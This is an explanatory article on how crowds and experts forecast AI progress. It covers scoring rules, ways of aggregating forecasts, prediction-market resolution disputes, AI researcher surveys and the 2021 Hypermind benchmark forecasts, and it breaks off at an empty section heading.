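# Crowd forecasting and meta-forecasting of AI developments

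## How forecasts about AI are asked, answered and scored

Crowd forecasting means asking many people for the probability of a future event and combining their answers into one forecast, called the aggregate. Since about 2020, forecasting websites, research institutes and betting exchanges have applied it to questions about artificial intelligence, such as what score AI systems will reach on a benchmark (a standard test), when general AI will arrive, or how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

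Meta-forecasting is work one level above that, and people use the word in three senses:

- predicting other people's forecasts, which some organisers reward when the true answer will come too late to score anyone (reciprocal scoring);
- studying forecasters' records, as *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, does for AI systems that make forecasts;
- combining existing forecasts into a new one, for instance by taking their median.

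### One question, from wording to answer

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance, looked for a near-term question on which their odds would differ. They chose whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for secondary-school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the odds they gave for this happening at any contest from 2022 to 2025, which were 8% for Christiano and 16% for Yudkowsky.

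The wording caused problems from the start because the two men had borrowed their terms from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to AI developers whose organisers wanted the winning system released as open source before the first day of the exam. Yudkowsky thought this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and stood by his 16% only as the probability that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano was forecasting the narrower event that an AI built before the exam would win gold at it. A system trained in October 2025 could satisfy Yudkowsky's version but not Christiano's.

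A market soon opened on Manifold, a site where people trade with play money. The market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Traders disagreed about whether a past exam could count. One argued that OpenAI's o3 model could settle the matter with a gold score on the 2024 exam, as long as it had never seen the problems. Another replied that o3 had not existed when students sat that exam. Christiano joined the discussion and said he would judge only by the 2025 contest. He later added that the system had to solve enough problems completely, with no partial credit, in 4.5 hours for each day's three problems. Its developers had to finalize the software and settings beforehand, and could not make a hundred attempts and report the best one. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

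In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a system that had solved five of the six problems, for 35 points, the minimum for gold. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), the IMO's president confirmed DeepMind's score, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its proofs. The Manifold price, which had swung between about 45% and 85% beforehand, jumped to 93%. The market then resolved to yes with Christiano's confirmation, according to a comment under his post.

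Other questions about the same feat were worded differently, and the events of July 2025 did less to settle them. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* reproduces a rule from Polymarket, a real-money exchange, that required the evidence to come from the Grand Challenge or from the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a prize for openly shared models. The market's trading volume was about $1 million, and the last trades listed priced Yes at a tenth of a cent on the dollar. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was still open in the autumn of 2025, with an estimate of August 2026. The bettor in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* adopted similar terms from Metaculus but removed the open-source condition, so a closed system was enough.

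Before the exam, a trader on a stricter market, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, noticed that real-money exchanges were near 30% while Manifold was near 70%. Someone replied that the exchanges' question was probably about open-source AI. If so, much of the 40-point gap came from the difference in questions rather than from disagreement about how good AI was at mathematics.

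Bettors can also learn less than they had hoped from a question that resolves clearly as yes. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) attributes AI's medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad partly to which problems were set, since the five that AI solved happened to be no harder than problems it could already solve, and the sixth was far harder.

### Question types and resolution

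The Olympiad bet was a binary (yes-or-no) question. The alternative is to ask for a quantity or a date. In *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*, the Metaculus user qumeric (2022) asked when AI would take gold in the equivalent programming contest. The question could have stayed open until the end of 2079. It resolved to 3 February 2025, about ten months before the crowd's central date.

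For such questions, Metaculus forecasters submit a probability curve over a range rather than a single number. On newer questions, they can also assign some probability to outcomes beyond either end of the range. A curve over dates implies a binary forecast for every cut-off, such as "by the end of 2025" or "by the end of 2026".

Resolution means both the moment a question gets its official answer and the rule that determines that answer. For questions about AI, the rule has to specify details that seem trivial but can decide who wins money. In many markets, people bet on who will have the "top" AI model according to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from users' votes between pairs of answers. The leaderboard has two versions, with and without "style control", its operators' adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. For the same check on 30 September 2025, the market in Struct's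 *Will Meta have the top AI model on September 30* used the ranking without style control, while the one in Struct's *Will OpenAI have the top AI model on September 30* used the ranking with it, so a different company could have come first in each.

By late 2026 the markets differed in more ways. Polymarket was asking which company would lead, while Kalshi, a US exchange, was asking which individual model would, according to the trade site DeFi Rate. Someone who backed one Claude model on Kalshi could lose if another Claude model led. Kalshi's check for December was due at 10 a.m. and Polymarket's at noon, so a release between those times could lead to different results.

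Someone also has to judge the outcome of each question. The Manifold market on the Olympiad relied on two named people to do this. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* used the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm that funds the prize, as verifiers. Careful drafting does not prevent every dispute, even on simpler matters than AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi and Polymarket both angered traders over whether the rapper Cardi B, who clearly appeared in a Super Bowl halftime show, had "performed" in it.

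### Who forecasts

Open platforms such as Metaculus let anyone register and post probabilities, and they rank forecasters by accuracy. Prediction markets let people trade contracts on whether an event will happen. If a contract pays a dollar when the event happens and nothing otherwise, a price of 30 cents corresponds roughly to a probability of 30%.

Markets have two weaknesses that matter for AI. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* points out that a story must already be large before it attracts enough traders to give a useful price. Distant questions also tie up traders' money, so few people have much reason to correct a wrong price on a question about 2040. An early trader who pushed the Olympiad market down from 58% to 40% thought the bet was a bargain, but complained in a comment on Christiano's post that the money would be locked up for years.

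Research groups recruit their forecasters instead. The idea of the superforecaster comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led in a tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Each year the project picked roughly the most accurate 2% of its volunteers and had them work in teams. The questions were mostly political and economic, such as whether a leader would lose office by a given date, and most had answers within a year. Success on them is good evidence of skill at similar questions, but much weaker evidence of skill at forecasting a technology several years ahead.

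Domain experts, by contrast, qualify by knowing the subject, whatever their forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought both groups together in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), and FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored their forecasts. FRI also surveyed educated members of the public for comparison.

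### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened; it is never above zero on a binary question, and closer to zero is better. Applied to the Olympiad bet, with two other forecasts for comparison, they give:

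| Forecast of gold | Brier if gold | Brier if no gold | Log if gold | Log if no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (Christiano) | 0.846 | 0.006 | −2.53 | −0.08 |
| 16% (Yudkowsky) | 0.706 | 0.026 | −1.83 | −0.17 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 90% | 0.010 | 0.810 | −0.11 | −2.30 |

Both men scored badly, though Yudkowsky scored better. Christiano had calculated in advance, using base-2 logarithms, that Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit if there was a gold, because his 16% was twice Christiano's 8%, and that he himself would earn about an eighth of a bit otherwise. One such result should change an observer's views only a little, as Christiano said.

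Both scores are "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best score on average by stating the probability they actually believe. Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* applies the simplest one, a score equal to the probability given to the correct outcome, to rolling a six with a fair die. An honest forecast of 17% earns 0.72 on average, while a dishonest 5% earns 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the log score, the honest forecast does better, averaging −0.45 compared with −0.54.

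For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.09 for an event with a 10% chance.

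The two scores diverge at extreme probabilities. Someone who gives an event 99.9% rather than 99% gains 0.009 in log score if it happens and loses 2.3 if it does not. If the event does not happen, the Brier scores for the two forecasts are nearly the same, at 0.998 and 0.980. Metaculus prefers log scores because of this difference, as it wants to forecast events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%. Forecasts of AI catastrophe often fall well within those ranges.

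Forecasters can also change their forecasts while a question is open, and Metaculus averages the score over time. If a question resolves to yes after ten months, someone who stayed at 10% for the first nine and moved to 90% for the last gets a Brier score of 0.73. That is only slightly better than the 0.81 they would have received by staying at 10% throughout.

### Scoring a quantity or a date

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to forecasts given as curves. The question's range is first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For every cut-off *x* in that range, the curve implies a probability *F*(*x*) that the outcome will be at most *x*, and this forecast can be given a Brier score. The CRPS is the average of these Brier scores over all cut-offs, and again lower is better.

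Take a forecaster with no idea at all, who spreads probability evenly, so that *F*(*x*) = *x*. If the outcome is *o*, the squared error is *x*² at cut-offs below *o* and (1 − *x*)² at cut-offs above it. Adding up the two stretches gives

CRPS = (*o*³ + (1 − *o*)³) / 3.

On a range scaled from 0 to 1, a forecaster who spreads probability evenly gets a CRPS of 0.083 if the outcome is in the middle and 0.333 if it is at either end. If outcomes fall evenly across the range, the average is 1/6, or about 0.167. A forecaster who puts all the probability on one point gets a CRPS equal to the distance between that point and the outcome.

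When a question's range is wide, a forecaster needs very little knowledge to beat the uniform forecast. Suppose a date question runs from 2020 to 2080 and the event comes in 2025. The uniform forecast scores 0.257. Someone who was certain of 2035 missed by ten years but still does better, with a score of 0.167.

There is also a log score for curves, which depends only on the curve's height at the outcome. CRPS depends on the whole curve and, on this scale, cannot exceed 1, so it penalizes overconfidence less severely.

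### Calibration and baselines

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. About 70% of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 70% should happen. Calibration alone is limited evidence of skill. If 40 of 100 questions resolve to yes, a forecaster who says 40% every time is calibrated. So is one who says 80% on 40 questions, of which 32 resolve to yes, and 13% on the other 60, of which 8 do. The second forecaster has a better Brier score, 0.13 compared with 0.24, because they could tell likely events from unlikely ones.

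Measuring calibration also takes many questions. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten independent events a 70% chance each, exactly seven will happen only about 27% of the time. The problem is worse for AI questions, because one unexpected advance can resolve many of them in the same direction.

A score therefore means little without a baseline, a simple rule that anyone could have followed. Always saying 50% earns a Brier score of 0.25, and picking probabilities at random earns 0.33 on average. The equivalent baseline for CRPS is the uniform forecast, which scores around 0.167, so a score of 0.16 shows real information on binary questions but almost none on quantities. Publications also calculate Brier scores differently. Some add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, according to *The theory of proper scoring rules* in the scoringrules software manual.

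These baselines are easy to beat when the questions are easy. If someone asks twenty times whether a dramatic event will happen this month, and it never does, a forecaster who always says 5% gets a Brier score of 0.0025 without knowing anything about the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* applies a harder test to the XPT, comparing its forecasters with a rule that predicts no change and a rule that extends the current trend. For a benchmark score that rose from 40% to 50% last year, those rules predict 50% and 60% for next year, and a forecaster has to be more accurate than both to add anything.

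Organisers can also compare forecasters with one another on the same questions. Metaculus does this with its Peer score, the average gap between one person's log score and everybody else's. This removes the advantage of answering easy questions. But *Scoring Rules* observes that when organisers measure people against the community's average, forecasters have a reason to skip any question on which they don't think they know more than the crowd.

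## How many forecasts are combined into one

Suppose five people forecast whether an AI system will pass a certain exam by the end of the year, and their answers are 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The aggregate can be 10%, 12%, 19% or 20%, depending on the formula used to combine them.

### The mean and the median

The mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of forecasters, *n*:

mean = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*.

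The mean of the five answers is 19.4%. The median is the middle answer, 10%. If the most confident forecaster moves from 60% to 95%, the mean rises to 26.4% but the median does not change. The median therefore limits the effect of cranks and typing errors, but it also limits the effect of a forecaster who has just learned something decisive. A trimmed mean is a compromise that leaves out the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest, which gives 11.7%.

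### Weights for recency and track record

Old forecasts go stale, and some forecasters are better than others. Weights can correct for both. The weighted mean multiplies each forecast by its weight *w* and divides by the total weight:

weighted mean = (*w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ).

The weighted median is the forecast at which the weights, added up from the lowest forecast to the highest, reach half their total.

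The Community Prediction on Metaculus is a median of this kind, with more weight on recent forecasts. The site has used a rule that numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest and gives forecast *k* a weight proportional to *e*^√*k*. If the five answers above arrived in rising order, their weights would be 2.7, 4.1, 5.7, 7.4 and 9.4, and the weighting would move the median from 10% to 20%. Among a hundred forecasts, the newest counts about 19 times as much as the fiftieth.

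A fixed rule like this discounts old forecasts at the same rate whether or not anything has happened since. *Kairosis* (Hassoun, Powell and MacKay, 2024) bases the discount on the forecasts themselves. For each moment while a question is open, its method estimates the probability that the forecasts before and after that moment follow different distributions. It then weights a median by the running total of these probabilities, so forecasts made after a likely break count for more.

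Weighting forecasters by track record requires past questions with known answers. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, measure a forecaster's accuracy as 1 minus their average Brier score. Someone who gave 50% and 70% to two events that both happened scores 0.83. A newcomer is assigned 0.75, the score for always saying 50%. They also count how often each person updates, because people who update often tend to be better forecasters, and they use past data to set how strongly each measure affects the weights. The weights can become very unequal. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm in which the most accurate forecaster counted about 16 times as much as the median one.

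### Averaging odds instead of probabilities

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*). The geometric mean of the odds multiplies the forecasters' odds together and takes the *n*th root:

*O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*), and the aggregate probability is *O*/(1 + *O*).

Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same result, which for the five answers is 11.9%.

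When all the forecasts lie between about 10% and 90%, the geometric mean of odds and the ordinary mean usually agree to within a few percentage points. For rare risks, they can differ by a large factor. If two forecasts of a catastrophe are 0.1% and 10%, their ordinary mean is 5.05%. Their odds are 1 to 999 and 1 to 9, and the geometric mean of those odds is about 1 to 95, or a probability of about 1.0%. If the lower forecast drops to 0.01%, the ordinary mean barely changes, to 5.005%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 0.33%.

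People disagree about whether to combine forecasts using the ordinary mean of the probabilities or the geometric mean of the odds. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone who knows nothing about a subject and asks two experts, who answer 1% and 10%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%, and the ordinary mean gives 5.5%. If exactly one expert is right and each is equally likely to be right, the ordinary mean is correct, because the probability is half of 1% plus half of 10%. The geometric mean makes more sense if both experts hold part of the evidence and a very low number reflects strong evidence.

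It is hard to know which case applies to forecasts of AI catastrophe. A forecast of 0.1% may come from someone with a good argument or from someone who has not thought about it much, and there is no series of resolved questions to tell them apart. The choice of formula changes the combined forecast for the pair above by a factor of nearly five, so a headline figure for AI risk means little without the formula used to calculate it.

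### Which errors averaging removes

The usual explanation of why crowds do well is that individual errors cancel. A short derivation shows how far this goes. Let the guesses be *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, their mean *m* and the truth *t*. Each person's error splits into two parts:

*xᵢ* − *t* = (*xᵢ* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*).

Square both sides and average over the forecasters. The cross term, 2(*m* − *t*) times the average of (*xᵢ* − *m*), is zero because deviations from a mean always sum to zero. What remains, after rearranging, is

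(*m* − *t*)² = average of (*xᵢ* − *t*)² − average of (*xᵢ* − *m*)².

In words, the squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the spread of their forecasts.

Suppose three people guess that the best AI system will score 20, 30 and 40 on a benchmark next year. Their mean is 30, and the variance of their guesses is 66.7. If the true score turns out to be 30, the average individual squared error is also 66.7, and averaging the guesses removes all of it. If the true score is 60, the average individual squared error is 966.7. The squared error of the mean is that figure minus the variance, or 900, so averaging removes only 7% of the error because all three guesses were too low.

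The identity also holds for probabilities, where *t* is 1 or 0, so the mean's Brier score is never worse than the forecasters' average score, though it can easily be worse than the best forecaster's. In the example, the person who guessed 40 had a squared error of 400.

A bigger crowd also does little to reduce a shared error. If every forecaster is off by the same amount *b* and adds an independent error with variance *s*², the expected squared error of the mean is *b*² + *s*²/*n*. With *b* = 30 and *s* = 10, that is 1,000 for one forecaster, 910 for ten and 901 for a hundred. Metaculus likewise says that crowd wisdom holds "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way". People who forecast AI developments are exposed to this problem because many of them read the same announcements and trend charts, as well as one another's forecasts.

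### Extremising

Averaging probabilities tends to produce timid aggregates. Noise has little room to push a forecast of 97% upwards and plenty of room to push it down, so the mean drifts towards 50%. Extremising pushes it back out. The usual formula raises the odds to a power *a*:

new probability = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ).

A forecast of 70% has odds of 2.33. Raising the odds to the power *a* = 2 gives 5.44, or a probability of 84%. With *a* = 1 nothing changes, and a value below 1 pulls the forecast towards 50%. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) applied one such parameter to the average log odds, using data from more than 1,300 experts.

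A combined forecast can be right to express more confidence than any of the individual forecasts. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) shows why with a coin example. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads. Each correctly gives a probability of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed. If they saw the same flip, the best combined forecast is still 2/3. If they saw separate flips, it is 4/5, because a fair coin lands heads twice in a row only a quarter of the time. The odds then rise from 2 to 4, as they do under extremising with *a* = 2. The individual forecasts are 2/3 in both cases, so no formula that uses only those forecasts can give the right answer in both.

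Extremising is therefore justified to the extent that forecasters have different evidence. In the model that Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar build on this idea, the amount of extremising should increase with the number, expertise and diversity of the forecasters, and decrease when they collaborate, share sources or face a harder problem. Forecasts from superforecasters working in teams need little or no extremising, because each member already knows most of what the others know.

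Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, object to the direction of the push as well as its size. They argue that the starting point should be the base rate, the probability everyone would give before seeing any particular evidence, and not 50%. Their example is rain in Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. Suppose two forecasters with independent evidence each say 30%. Both have moved up from 10%, and the combined forecast should be higher still. Bayes' rule divides the squared odds by the base-rate odds:

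(3/7)² ÷ (1/9) = 1.65, or a probability of 62%.

Squaring the odds in the usual way instead lowers the forecast to 16%. The forecast should go above 30% because each forecaster has already allowed for the base rate, so a plain average counts it twice. This correction shrinks when the forecasters share much of their evidence, and it can reverse, making the best aggregate closer to the base rate than the average is.

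Extremising makes a forecast less accurate when the crowd is already overconfident. Suppose that events to which a crowd gives 70% happen only 60% of the time. The avoidable part of its expected Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated and the true probability, is 0.01. Extremising to 84% raises it to 0.06. Peker and Wilkening (2024), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, warn that when forecasters start from the same biased prior, pushing the aggregate away from 50% can amplify that bias.

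This reduces small probabilities sharply. With *a* = 2, a 1% forecast of catastrophe becomes 0.01%, and with *a* = 1.5 it becomes 0.1%. Someone who applied an exponent fitted to political questions would cut the forecast by a factor of ten on the assumption that people who say 1% are too cautious.

### How prices combine forecasts

In a prediction market, trading combines the forecasts into a price. If a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens costs 50 cents, someone who believes the event has a 70% chance expects to profit by buying until the price reaches 70 cents. People who think the event is less likely than the price implies sell, and the price moves until nobody is both willing and able to push it further.

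In an ordinary exchange every buyer needs a seller, so a question with few traders can be stuck at an outdated price. The economist Robin Hanson designed an automated market maker that always offers to trade. With *Y* shares of "yes" and *N* shares of "no" sold so far, it sets

price of "yes" = *e*^(*Y*/*b*) / (*e*^(*Y*/*b*) + *e*^(*N*/*b*)),

where a larger *b* makes the price harder to move. In the play-money markets that Atanasov and colleagues studied, *b* was 250 and each contract paid $100, so buying 100 "yes" shares moved a new market from $50 to $59.87. A trader convinced of 70% would have needed about 212 shares, at a cost of some $12,800, and each trader started with $10,000. A market thus gives more weight to people with more money. After many questions these are partly the people who have been right before, which makes wealth a rough form of weighting by track record.

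In a randomised comparison on 147 questions, the automated market maker produced more accurate prices than an ordinary exchange, especially where few people traded.

### Tests on tournament data

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from the IARPA tournament of 2011 to 2015. Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the wisdom of crowds*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 participants to either a market or polls, in which people state probabilities directly. Across 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polls in both seasons. Team polls became more accurate than the market once the researchers weighted forecasts by recency and past performance and then recalibrated the result.

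Seven years later *Crowd prediction systems* added the question of who is in the crowd. On 136 questions from the tournament's last season, it compared superforecasters with everyone else, in polls and in markets with an automated market maker. The polls used a full algorithm with recency weights, performance weights and an extremising exponent of 1.32 for superforecasters and 1.5 for the rest. These are the average Brier scores on the doubled scale, where always saying 50% earns 0.5:

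| | Superforecasters | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Polls of teams | 0.156 | 0.203 |
| Market | 0.173 | 0.215 |

The groups of other forecasters were about three times as large as the superforecasters' groups but did clearly worse. The gap between polls and markets was small enough to be due to chance. A plain mean of the superforecasters' answers beat the full algorithm applied to the other forecasters' answers, with a score 15% lower. On this evidence, the choice of forecasters matters more than the choice of formula. The comparison of polls with markets is weaker for superforecasters because many picked their own system and most of the rest stayed with the one in which they had qualified.

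Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues used the same tournament to study why combining forecasts improves accuracy. Among untrained people working alone, 30 days before the answer was known, averaging improved the expected Brier score by 0.07 by cancelling noise, but worsened it by 0.02 by drifting towards 50% and blurring what individuals knew. Averaging on a stretched scale similar to log odds avoided most of that loss. Increasing the crowd from 5 people to 75 added little. Markets did best among the methods that need no past data, because they also reduced bias and brought in information that averages lose. For superforecasters, the statistical methods that need no past data differed only slightly, and the differences were not statistically significant.

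An earlier test by Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar seemed to favour more elaborate methods. On forecasts of 123 events by 44 superforecasters, the mean scored 0.132, the geometric mean of odds 0.128, and a formula based on the researchers' model of shared and private evidence 0.123. Always forecasting the overall frequency of 19% would have scored 0.152. But one badly missed event can shift an average over 123 events by as much as 0.008, so a single event could change the ranking of the three methods.

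The forecasting platform Metaculus has a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which weights people by past performance and extremises the combined forecast, moving it closer to 0% or 100%. According to a comment under *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions*, it had a Brier score of 0.122 across questions on all topics, compared with 0.127 for the simpler Community Prediction (lower is better).

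The tournament results don't transfer easily to long-range questions about AI. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues included only questions open for at most 180 days, and their longest horizon was about 60 days. Even at that horizon, recalibration sometimes added noise because it had fitted chance patterns in the past data. For distant events, about which most forecasters are roughly equally ignorant, they suggest the simpler approach of giving everyone relevant base rates and then averaging their forecasts. But general AI has no agreed base rate, and there is little past data for fitting any adjustment. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Anyone who wants performance weights or an extremising exponent for long-range AI questions would therefore have to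 take them from shorter-range questions.

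## Early expert surveys and the first crowd forecasts of AI benchmarks, 2016 to 2023

Before anyone organised crowds to forecast AI, most predicted dates for advanced AI came from surveys of AI researchers. The best-known series of surveys began in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, which asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015 when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and took the mean of the curves, which gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence within nine years and a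 50% chance within 45.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues put similar questions to a new sample in late 2019 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran the largest survey in autumn 2023, widening the pool from two conferences to six publication venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

| Survey | Answers | Response rate | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
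| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2019 | 296 usable, of 524 | 20% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |

The 2019 survey used an easier milestone than the others, requiring machines to outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks rather than all tasks. Zhang's team also resurveyed the 2016 respondents and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. This group's forecast for the original, stricter milestone had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the change could be due to chance because the group was so small.

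A 2022 survey again put the date at 2060. In little more than a year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 launched, the date fell by 13 years to 2047.

### How wording moved the dates

In each survey, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could do every *occupation*, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 the 50% point was 122 years away for occupations and 45 years away for tasks. In 2023 it was 2116 for occupations and 2047 for tasks. Since jobs consist of tasks, the answers should have been close, and Grace and colleagues do not know why they differed. People who got the occupations question had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, although the question asked only about feasibility.

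A subtler change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. Both versions measure the same probability curve. But in 2016, according to Levermore (2023), who later scored part of that survey, people asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 40 years, while people asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of 30%. In the 2023 survey, respondents given fixed probabilities put the 50% point 17 years away, and those given fixed years put it 34 years away.

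Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019. They describe timelines as 57% shorter under fixed probabilities, but their regression coefficient, −0.57 on the logarithm of the number of years, implies timelines about 43% shorter. Nobody has shown which version of the question produces more accurate forecasts. Grace's teams gave the two versions equal weight, so the headline date of 2047 combines two very different answers.

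Forecasts also varied with where respondents had studied. In 2016, those who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. Seniority and citation counts did not predict respondents' forecasts.

### The researchers' record

All three teams doubted that AI researchers were good forecasters. In 2017 Grace and colleagues cited a long-running study in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. They hoped forecasts of AI would be more accurate, because long-run technical progress is often regular and averaging many answers helps. Zhang and colleagues warned that leading experts "do not necessarily make the best forecasts". By 2024 Grace and colleagues were citing the surveys themselves as evidence, because the answers were so scattered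 that few could be near the truth, and small changes in wording changed them a lot. They still considered AI researchers among the people best placed to make an educated guess.

The 2016 respondents also forecast when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing good Python code, and some of these forecasts could be checked sooner. In February 2023 Levermore estimated that the experts had expected about nine of the milestones to be reached by then, and he judged that ten had been. Their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, which would have been worse if their timelines had been either longer or shorter by a factor of 1.5.

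That shows the experts were about right on the overall pace. It is weaker evidence that they knew which milestones would come first. Someone who gave all 32 milestones the same 28% chance (nine in 32) would have scored 0.22. AI had advanced faster than the experts expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. Levermore's method also put the experts at a disadvantage, because it rounded most of their probabilities down. If an expert gave a milestone a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, Levermore counted the forecast for five and a half years as 10%.

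Whether a milestone had been reached was also a matter of opinion. Zhang and colleagues counted victory at Atari video games as achieved in March 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark. Levermore's table lists beating professionals at all Atari games as still not achieved three years later. According to Zhang's team, the 2016 respondents had given the Atari milestone a 50% chance of being reached by late 2033. Their forecast for poker was also about two years too late. But they had expected about four milestones to be reached by the start of 2022, and Zhang's team counted two, so these late forecasts were not typical.

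### The Hypermind commission of 2021

A survey respondent lost nothing by being wrong. The 2016 questionnaire took about 12 minutes and paid people for finishing it, whatever they answered. In 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, tried paying for accuracy instead. It commissioned six questions from Hypermind, a platform whose forecasters earn money according to how well their probabilities score. Two of the six, as Bounded Regret's *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021) explains, were geopolitical. The other four asked for the best score that any AI system would have reached on a benchmark by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025:

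- MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions that require a worked-out answer;
- MMLU, multiple-choice exams in many subjects, from high-school to professional level;
- Something Something v2, which tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in a short video;
- CIFAR-10 robust accuracy, which tests whether a system still labels small pictures correctly after someone has altered them to fool it.

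Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool covering all four years. Between 60 and 70 people submitted probability distributions.

Hypermind's forecasts for MATH startled Steinhardt. The best system at the time scored 6.9%, and the median forecasts were 12.7% for 2022, about 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, with a range of roughly 40% to 60% for 2025. He had expected the benchmark to stay hard for years and was not sure his own range would have reached 50%. Someone had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

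These were the results after the first year:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the crowd's 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No, far above |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No, above |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

On MATH, AI almost reached in one year the level that the crowd had expected after four. Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, told a workshop that progress had been much faster than the forecasters predicted. The later forecasts were also too low. Barnett's separate Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (2021), resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025, while Hypermind's crowd had forecast 52% for a date six months later.

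The record of 50.3% belonged to Minerva, a language model that Google announced on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. The previous best score was about 7%, so the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if Google had waited one more day. The size of the 2022 miss therefore owes a good deal to luck, as will often happen when a benchmark that moves in jumps is checked once a year. But the crowd's forecast for 2023 was only 21%, which would still have been too low after any plausible delay in Minerva's announcement.

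Google had trained an existing large model further on technical writing, had it reason step by step, and taken the most common answer from many attempts at each problem. This voting alone added almost 17 percentage points, compared with 7 from making the model nearly nine times larger. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had reported that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms if this continued. That was largely right about what progress would require, but researchers found the methods within about a year.

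### Excuses for the crowd

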